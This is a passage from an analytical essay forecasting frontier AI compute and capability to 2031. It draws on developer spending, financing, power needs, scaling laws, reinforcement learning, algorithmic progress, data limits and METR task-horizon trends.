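$$s(t) = 0.20 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The two developers' combined share of all chips doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. By year six the formula gives an impossible share of more than 100%. It becomes unreliable before then, because two developers with 80% of all chips can outgrow the world total by at most another 25% ($0.80 \times 1.25 = 1$). Once they hold every chip, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's.

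The assumption that the world total will keep tripling is generous. The stock tripled in 2025 because most of the chips in it were new. If purchases grow by a factor of 2.2 a year, the stock's growth must eventually slow to the same rate. If the world total grows at that rate instead of tripling, the two developers' share doubles in 14 months and reaches 100% in less than three years.

OpenAI and Anthropic won't get all of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI points out that other companies have tied up much of the remaining compute in long contracts, and Google and Meta have little reason to hand over what they own. If the two companies' share rises from about 27% at the end of 2026 (one year along the curve above) to 60% at the end of 2031, it will have grown by a factor of 2.25. They would then have about 60 times as much compute as now on the fading path and 18 times as much on the flat path.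 Extending the recent fourfold annual growth for five years gives 1,024 times as much, about 17 times the fading-path figure. This gap appears without any dramatic change in spending, and it is the largest correction that a compute forecast to 2031 needs.

If developers kept quadrupling their compute every year after the headroom was gone, the industry would have to about triple its spending each year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $9 trillion in 2029.

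### Customers, training and experiments

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows in unusual detail how a developer uses its compute. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or 66%. Free access to Claude accounted for up to $640 million.

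Serving customers now takes 27% of compute spending, down from 44% a year earlier. Over that year, spending on research compute grew about fivefold while total compute spending grew less than fourfold, so a forecaster who followed only the total would have underestimated the growth in compute for building better models.

The shift could reverse. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. If it served more of that demand by halving the research share from 66% to 33%, it would lose the equivalent of six months of growth in research compute at a rate of four times a year, or more than ten months at 2.2 times a year.

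The estimate doesn't separate final training runs from experiments, and Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads. A developer that shares compute this way can keep enlarging its biggest training run for a while after growth in its total compute slows, by taking compute from experiments.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have lined up

Anthropic's compute spending grew 3.8 times, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. With chips 30% more cost-effective, triple the spending buys about four times the compute, which is consistent with OpenAI's record.

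OpenAI's plans already include a slowdown in growth. Its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, after their power use had tripled in each of the two previous years. The company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI interprets that as perhaps 12 GW, which would mean growing 2.5 times a year.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. The latter amount is four times the annual rate of the first half of 2026, so another year of fourfold growth is largely under contract.

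After that, the contracts cover less of the spending needed to sustain this growth. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), citing Reuters, the company expected nearly half of a slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion to fall before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's payments leaves about $375 billion for the following 39 months, or some $115 billion a year. To quadruple its spending again, Anthropic would need to spend about $280 billion in the year to September 2028. It will surely sign more deals, but it can also get out of some of these, because about $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions.

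### Lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that compute growth would slow because each round of investment would take longer as clusters grew. Nobody will commit to a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake would be ruinous, so investors pay for a larger cluster, wait for the product it makes possible, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next step. Each round takes at least as long as the slowest piece of infrastructure takes to build, and larger clusters need infrastructure that takes longer.

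| What has to happen | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million–1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

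Edelman and Ho conclude from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. They start from OpenAI's stock of compute in 2025, worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but they estimate that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The length of that delay depends on how the extra time adds up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Edelman and Ho get 2035 because they let the delays accumulate as the stock grows. They also concede that the true effect might be half as large and that builders can move quickly, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

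So far the slowdown hasn't come. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 2.2 times between mid-2024 and mid-2025 and is now on course to triple in a year. One reason is that a developer with a small share of the world's chips can rent what others have built instead of building its own. Anthropic did this when it took over all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents, part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year). The other reason is that buyers no longer wait for results before committing to more compute. Anthropic has already arranged for deliveries of Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031.

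Neither reason defeats the argument when the forecast runs to 2031. The leaders can rent compute only while others have spare chips. Once those run out, getting more compute will require more chip factories, and a factory that takes four to five years to build must be under way by about 2027 to add to the supply in 2031. New factory announcements over the coming year will therefore be a better predictor of compute in 2031 than capex guidance for 2027.

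### Whether the money holds out

The big companies have nearly used up their own cash. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, notes that the five companies' nine-month cash deficit is the first in data going back to 2011. They had already cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so further cuts would save little. Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in the third quarter, but its capital spending was $75.9 billion, and it raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt.

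Operating cash flow grew by 29% over the year. If it keeps growing at that rate while capital spending grows 70% a year, the five companies' shortfall would be about $330 billion in 2027, $940 billion in 2028 and $2.1 trillion in 2029. They issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of this year, according to LaC News24. Borrowing might cover the 2027 shortfall, but by 2029 the 70% path would require either much faster growth in cash flow or more borrowing than anyone has yet sought.

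Shareholders are already uneasy. PYMNTS reports that only 16% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey wanted companies in general to raise capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Customers are more optimistic. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets.

The best argument that funding will last is the growth in developers' revenue. You and Bye calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their annualized revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. (Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.) You and Bye are cautious about extrapolating this growth, and suggest that coding agents may have caused a one-time spurt like the one that followed ChatGPT.

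The third-quarter results support that caution. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% on the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, after rising 144% in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company also fell back into an operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to extra capacity rented at short notice. Growth of 47% a quarter would still increase revenue more than fourfold in a year. But four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due on Anthropic's contracts over the next twelve months. New capital can cover the gap for now. Observer reports that Anthropic expected about $84.6 billion from its stock offering and a private placement.

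Developers can also have others borrow for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of the $50 billion build-out that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers most of what the lenders lose on $30 billion of the debt. The largest portion of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not cover, pays 8.5%.

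Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings for Anthropic's use, and Google guarantees the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for the next year or two, but the case is weaker for 2031, because lenders relied on Broadcom for 87% of the TPU debt and the guarantors can back only a limited amount of debt. Google's parent, Alphabet, had negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Broadcom and Google also sell to the same AI market, so a slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would probably hurt its guarantors at the same time.

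### Memory and power

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion within three months, mainly because of multiyear contracts for memory chips. It expects $203 billion of these purchases to fall in its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028. If they were the entire cost of the products it sells that year, and its margin stayed the same, revenue would be about $800 billion, 1.7 times the current pace. This crude calculation suggests that Nvidia is preparing for another year of close to 70% growth.

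Contracts like these secure the supply of memory but don't make it cheap. Meta cited higher component prices as a reason for raising its capex forecast earlier this year. If higher memory prices canceled out a year's improvement in chips, 70% more spending would buy 70% more compute instead of 120%.

Electricity is harder to order in advance. At the end of 2025, OpenAI ran about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 GW. That is 0.9 million per gigawatt, a third more than the year before. If that efficiency keeps improving by a third every year, the world's AI chips will need about 570 GW at the end of 2031 on the 70% path, compared with about 22 GW for all the chips sold by the end of 2025. They will need about 260 GW on the fading path and about 80 GW if spending stays flat, all before counting power for cooling.

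A large nuclear reactor supplies roughly 1 GW, so even the fading path requires adding the equivalent of about 45 reactors a year. Developers are looking for ways to get power without the grid. Observer cites a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that Anthropic has agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators. In June the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Faster connections would help from about 2028 on, when existing contracts cover less of the growth and the leaders' headroom is running out.

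## Turning compute into capability

A developer can spend compute on teaching a model to predict text, on reinforcement learning (letting it attempt problems and rewarding success) or on longer reasoning each time someone uses it. All three have made models better, but at very different rates, so a forecast based on the number of chips also depends on how developers use them.

### What a tenfold increase buys

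Training on text takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A larger model can store finer patterns. More text helps largely because much of what a model could learn is rare. A fact may appear too few times in a trillion tokens for the model to learn it, but ten trillion tokens would contain about ten times as many examples. Whatever the model hasn't learned by then is even rarer and takes more text to learn.

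Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the error, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. $E$ is the error that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. $A/N^a$ is the extra error from the model's limited size, and $B/D^b$ is the extra error from limited text. The constants $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as the model and the text grow. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team trained to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute, because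 it learned from four times as much text.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later refitted the formula to 240 data points and found exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for text, compared with 0.339 and 0.285 in the original fit.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a total error of 2.40, made up of a floor of 1.8 and 0.3 each from the size and text terms. With ten times the compute, its developer can multiply both parameters and text by $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The size term shrinks to $10^{-0.348/2} \approx 67\%$ of its earlier value and the text term to about 66%, so the total error falls to 2.20. Another tenfold increase brings it to 2.06, and one more to 1.98. Each drop is about a third smaller than the one before and takes ten times as much compute. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 9% to 11%, then 13%, then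 14%, and cannot exceed 17%.

Forecasts use the Chinchilla formula to extrapolate, which is where it is least accurate. *Skaling* (2026), a paper that proposes a replacement, reports that the formula's errors far outside the fitted range were about three times as large as those inside it for one set of training runs, and about six times as large for another.

Developers also depart from the formula's optimum on purpose. The formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio only minimizes error for a given training budget. A smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) says frontier models now exceed the optimal ratio by up to 100 times.

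### From error to tasks

A lower error means the model guesses better on average, but it doesn't show which tasks the model will be able to do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work by Rylan Schaeffer and others to connect error to success on tasks. Suppose a task requires $T$ correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each right with probability $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is now only the part of the error above the floor. If the tokens are independent, the chance of success is $e^{-LT}$.

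At $L = 0.05$, a model would succeed at a 10-token task 61% of the time and at a 100-token task 0.7% of the time. If the error halves three times, the success rates rise to 94% and 54%. Someone who tested only the long task would see a useless model suddenly become a decent one, even though the error had been shrinking steadily. Real tasks are messier, since models can correct their mistakes, but this is a good reason to distrust both claims that a model can't do a task at all and claims that its ability has suddenly jumped.

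Fogelson and colleagues calculate from the original Chinchilla fit that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. With the refitted exponents, the same calculation gives about 50 times as much.

Scores on whole benchmarks are more predictable than scores on single tasks. Fogelson and colleagues cite work by David Owen and by Yangjun Ruan and others. Owen fitted S-shaped curves to scores on two large benchmarks as a function of compute. Ruan and others found that the main factor behind many benchmark scores rises with the logarithm of compute, and the study behind the ECI found the same relationship for its capability scale. Epoch AI could use a model's overall capability alone to predict its scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 results (an average $R^2$ of 0.81). Claude models tended to do better than predicted at coding and worse on tests involving images.

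The study also allows a rough estimate of the gain in ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, for which the first chapter used an invented figure. Epoch AI measured how capability rose with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each generation trained with a single recipe. Converted to the ECI's scale, the gain is about 10 points per tenfold increase, ranging from 7 to 12 across the three generations. A forecast made this way can still be wrong if methods change. Epoch AI found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models arrived.

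### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, with two charts that had no numbers on their compute axes. One showed scores rising with compute used for reinforcement learning (RL), and the other with compute used at run time, when the model thinks through a problem. The philosopher Toby Ord compared their slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more run-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 fits this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

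RL was still worth the money because spending on it started so small. In Ord's illustration, RL for o1 added 1% to the cost of training on text, and ten times as much RL for o3 added 10%. The total training cost rose by less than a tenth, and the model improved as much as if it had used three times as many tokens on every request. A company with hundreds of millions of users would rather pay for the extra training than for the extra tokens.

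Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) adds little to total training compute only while RL uses much less compute than training on text. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025.

Each GPT generation took about 100 times more training compute than the last. Ord cites estimates that a model needs about 1,000 times more run-time compute to match one such jump, which implies about a million times more RL compute. Scaling up that much from Grok 4's level would take five years of the world's electricity. In October 2025, he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute. After that, developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

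Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this but doubts that the burden will last. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5–10 each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but its total cost was still only about a third of o4-mini's. At the fast end of the range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first completes it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI acknowledges that these figures may overstate progress, since small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere.

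Falling costs largely address the worry about wide use, but they help less at the frontier, where each new model takes on tasks that are still expensive.

Epoch AI also thinks the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because it consists of a few points read off charts without numbers. In one experiment on RL methods, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope would halve the exponent, reducing 10,000 (10⁴) to 100 (10²), the same figure as for longer reasoning. The experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows that such an improvement is possible but not that it happened in those models.

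Progress since then doesn't show the slowdown we would expect if RL were exhausted. The top ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 166 in September 2026, slightly faster than the average since 2024. Ord could reply that this was the last cheap tenfold increase in RL compute, or that the newer models reason for longer. Settling this would require comparing models from successive years with the same token budget per task. At Anthropic, at least, longer reasoning has not yet crowded out research, since the share of its compute spending that goes to serving customers has been falling.

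### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Multiplying that factor by the growth in physical compute gives the growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts annual growth at 1.5 times for compute per dollar, 2.5 times for investment and 3 times for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25 times a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Over five years, 11.25 times a year compounds to about 180,000 times. Other published estimates of algorithmic progress are sixfold and 60-fold a year, which would raise the five-year total to 5.8 million and 580 billion times respectively.

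*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest estimate. It uses models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less model size and text later models needed to reach the same prediction error. The estimate covers only training on text.

The sixfold rate comes from Epoch AI's benchmark study. It uses the slope from the Llama models to calculate how much of the frontier's progress came from compute, and attributes the rest to better methods and data. Each Llama generation had only four models, and the results ranged from no progress to 50-fold a year.

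*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest amount of training compute that had so far been enough to reach each level of capability. The median rate of decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was 60-fold.

The MIRI figure describes the compute others need to match a level that some model has already reached. Matching a level is much easier than reaching it first, because the newcomer can train on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability for 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The period MIRI measured also includes the introduction of reasoning models, which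 Epoch AI estimates was worth about a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Even if 60 is perfectly accurate, it is the wrong number for forecasting the best model in 2031, and would be more useful for predicting when a small company can match today's leaders.

Epoch AI's guess in its newsletter is that algorithmic progress runs at 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. A forecast is still possible despite this wide range because the rate of algorithmic progress and the return to compute are linked. The more of past progress a forecaster credits to compute, the less is left to credit to methods. The table uses Epoch AI's separate estimates for each Llama generation and three rates of compute growth: the recent fourfold a year, the 2.3-fold a year that leading developers would manage on the fading spending path, and no growth.

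| Slope taken from | ECI points per tenfold compute | Gain from methods, per year | Yearly ECI gain, compute × 4 | Compute × 2.3 | Compute flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10 | 5 times | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 2 | 12 | 4 times | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 20 times | 13 | 11 | 9 |

The rows nearly agree because each pair of numbers has to reproduce the same past progress. Combining the 12 points from Llama 2 with the 20-fold rate from Llama 3.1 would give about 22 points a year, well above anything Epoch AI has observed. A forecaster should therefore take both numbers from the same fit. On the fading path, the top score would reach about 224 at the end of 2031 instead of 240. The shortfall might appear late, since Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that capability lags a slowdown in compute by two or three years.

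### Gains that only appear at scale

All of this assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace when compute grows more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed without each one. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes since LSTMs, the main design for language models before 2017, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

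That is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. To look for the rest of the gain, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design that replaced them, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale: LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to 2023 compute budgets gives an advantage of 352 times. Multiplying that by 3.7 for the move to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text, and by 2.6 for everything else, gives a total gain of about 3,360 times.

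The two changes whose value depends on scale make up 88% of this total in logarithmic terms. So a developer could adopt the Transformer in 2017, discover nothing more, and still appear to make rapid "algorithmic progress" over LSTMs just by buying more chips. In an illustration by Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of modern Transformers trained on ever larger budgets improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to an ordinary Transformer.

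On these figures, discoveries made after the original Transformer had improved efficiency at most about 10-fold (3.7 × 2.6) by 2023, or about 1.5 times a year. Patel and Han found a similar rate when they trained small models on the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on fairly easy benchmarks. Recipes and text together improved efficiency 1.57 times a year. Over the whole period, better text alone improved it 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold, which supports Beren Millidge's thesis in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

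If compute stopped growing and methods improved by only 1.5 times a year, the ECI would rise by about 2 points a year instead of the 7 to 9 in the table. This is probably too pessimistic, because neither experiment covers reinforcement learning or text written by other models, and both used very little compute. The Transformers in Gundlach's scaling runs had at most 29 million parameters, and the 352 figure comes from extrapolating across several powers of ten. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and gains from scale can't explain that improvement. Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress mainly to many small changes that add up.

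A slowdown in spending would reduce compute and probably some algorithmic progress too. Researchers could also miss methods that help only large models, because these look unremarkable in small-scale tests. Some of the spending on better methods isn't counted as capital expenditure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

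### Hooker, Sutskever and LeCun

Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Smaller models keep beating much larger ones, and scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error far better than its performance on tasks.

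Hooker is right about both facts. But a small model that beats a much larger, older one shows that methods improved, and the same methods might do even better with more compute. Her thesis needs evidence that the return to compute is shrinking. The Llama slopes provide a little evidence, because the newest of the three generations gained 7 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the older two gained 10 and 12. But Epoch AI is suspicious of the newest estimate and can't explain it. A 2026 argument from Patel and Han also counts against Hooker's thesis. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping huge training runs stable and within memory. If so, methods and scale complement each other, and counting only the compute that a method saves understates its value to a large developer.

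Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that researchers explored ideas until about 2020, then spent five years scaling up one recipe, and have now returned to an "age of research" with bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said that models generalize much worse than people do.

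Based on the Llama slopes, a hundredfold increase in compute adds about 20 ECI points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Whether that gain is transformative is a matter of judgment. The results of 2026 fit Sutskever's view better than the rising scores suggest, since much of the recent gain seems to come from new training methods and better data. His point about generalization also fits the failures of top-scoring models in Epoch AI's tests on its own work. In an age of research, developers would still need compute for experiments, but there is no scaling law for ideas, so the return on that compute would be harder to predict.

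Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Children take in enormous amounts of sight, sound and touch before they learn to speak, whereas a language model starts from text. He considers it hopeless to predict every detail of a video the way these models predict tokens, because the number of possible next frames is practically infinite. He thinks a machine should instead learn to predict an abstract summary of what happens next.

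Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026 that would be hard to explain if language models could only recombine what they had read: a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts (many with machine-checkable proofs) and nearly a thousand security flaws found in the Linux kernel. But these are all symbolic tasks whose answers can often be checked automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. LeCun's objection remains open for robots and for anything that depends on physical intuition. It matters much less for a forecast of the ECI, which consists mainly of benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning.

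### Running out of text

The most concrete threat to scaling is the supply of text. If the largest models of 2030 use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025, as Epoch AI projects, and developers split the increase evenly between parameters and text, they will need $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times as much text. The internet won't grow that fast. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text four or five times with almost no loss compared with fresh text, though they tested this on collections far smaller than today's. Even with five passes through the same text, developers would need about six times as much distinct text as in 2025.

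In the invented example above, three tenfold increases in compute lowered the error from 2.40 to 1.98. If the developer had no new text and could only enlarge the model, the same increases would lower the error to 2.13, and no budget could bring it below 2.10. After the first tenfold increase, the error would be only slightly higher than with new text (2.23 instead of 2.20). A text shortage therefore takes effect gradually, so a forecaster looking for a sudden stop may miss it.

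Frontier developers have more room to increase compute without new text than the example suggests. A model trained on 100 times the optimal amount of text per parameter could grow 100-fold on the same text before it reached Chinchilla's ratio, which would use 100 times the compute. Developers avoided building the larger model because it would cost more to run, but they could still build it if text runs short.

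They can also produce data. Genewein and colleagues think that models may get past the limit fairly smoothly by learning from their own attempts, in simulations and in the real world. Patel and Han are less sure. They did not test how well machine-written text replaces human writing, though companies use it widely, and they warn that progress in training on text would stall if it added little. Reinforcement learning already avoids part of the problem, because it needs tasks with checkable answers rather than more prose. It is weakest where answers are hard to check, which includes much office work.

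Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data limits would slow the acceleration of AI progress but not prevent it. But *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post that shares Millidge's essay, predicts that data will run out between 2028 and 2031, just when further growth in compute will require new chip factories. Developers would then have to use more of their chips to produce data while the supply of chips grew more slowly.

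## Extending the task-length trend and correcting it for slower compute growth

METR's time-horizon estimates lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against model release dates. Extending that line to 2031 gives a forecast that avoids most of the conversions so far and requires no budget figures. But the trend will continue only if whatever produced it continues, and growing compute was probably a large part of that.

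METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR runs the model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the time skilled people need, and takes the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result is an average over quite different tasks. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

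In January, METR (2026) re-estimated models' horizons with a larger set of tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 from March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours.

### Twelve hours, extended by 70 months

December 2031 is 70 months after February 2026. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it will then be

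$$Y = 12 \times 2^{70/d} \text{ hours}$$

A doubling time of seven months gives ten doublings over this period, which would bring the task length to about 12,000 hours. The table compares this with faster rates and shows when each trend reaches one month of full-time work (167 hours).

| Basis for the rate | Doubling time | Reaches one month of work | December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 7 months | Spring 2028 | 12,000 hours |
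| Models since 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 | 950,000 hours |
| A common figure for recent progress | 4 months | Spring 2027 | 2.2 million hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 | 190 million hours |

Even rounding the doubling time matters over such a long period. METR's exact figure for models since 2019 is 196 days, or about six and a half months. Using that instead of seven months gives about 22,000 hours rather than 12,000.

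Twelve thousand hours is about six years of one person's work, which is imaginable as a single task, such as writing a large piece of software alone. But 2.2 million hours is 1,100 years of work, and METR only counts something as one task if people can't trivially split it into independent pieces. (A thousand one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.) Hardly any project would take one person 1,100 years and also be hard to divide among a team, so the three larger results are best read as beyond the range where task length is a meaningful measure.

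### Where the spread comes from

The 7-month, 131-day and 89-day doubling times all come from METR's data and differ mainly in the year the fit begins. A fit that starts in 2019 includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, from a period when horizons about tripled each year, while one that starts in 2024 covers only the recent period of 17-fold annual growth.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but acknowledges that they measure a slightly different quantity. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure is also wide, from 107 to 161 days, so that row of the table could be anywhere from about 120,000 to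 12 million hours.

Errors in the human completion times affect a long forecast much less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated METR's human completion times as estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3. This would put the seven-month result between 5,300 and 28,000 hours, a small range compared with the table's. The analysis could not test for a more worrying bias. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

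The long window has more data but is less relevant than the short one. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, accepts that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year but predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. This is the same reasoning as Ord's about the last cheap tenfold increase. METR fits an exponential because linear and hyperbolic curves fit the models up to March 2025 much worse. It doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The exponential's good fit is therefore no evidence that a ceiling is far away.

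### Past the longest tasks

All of the 2031 figures are far above the range that METR's January task set can measure. METR warns on its tracker that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Starting from 12 hours, even the seven-month line passes 16 hours within three months, and METR added the warning on May 8, together with its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Estimates below that limit were already imprecise. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes the 12-hour estimate for its successor.

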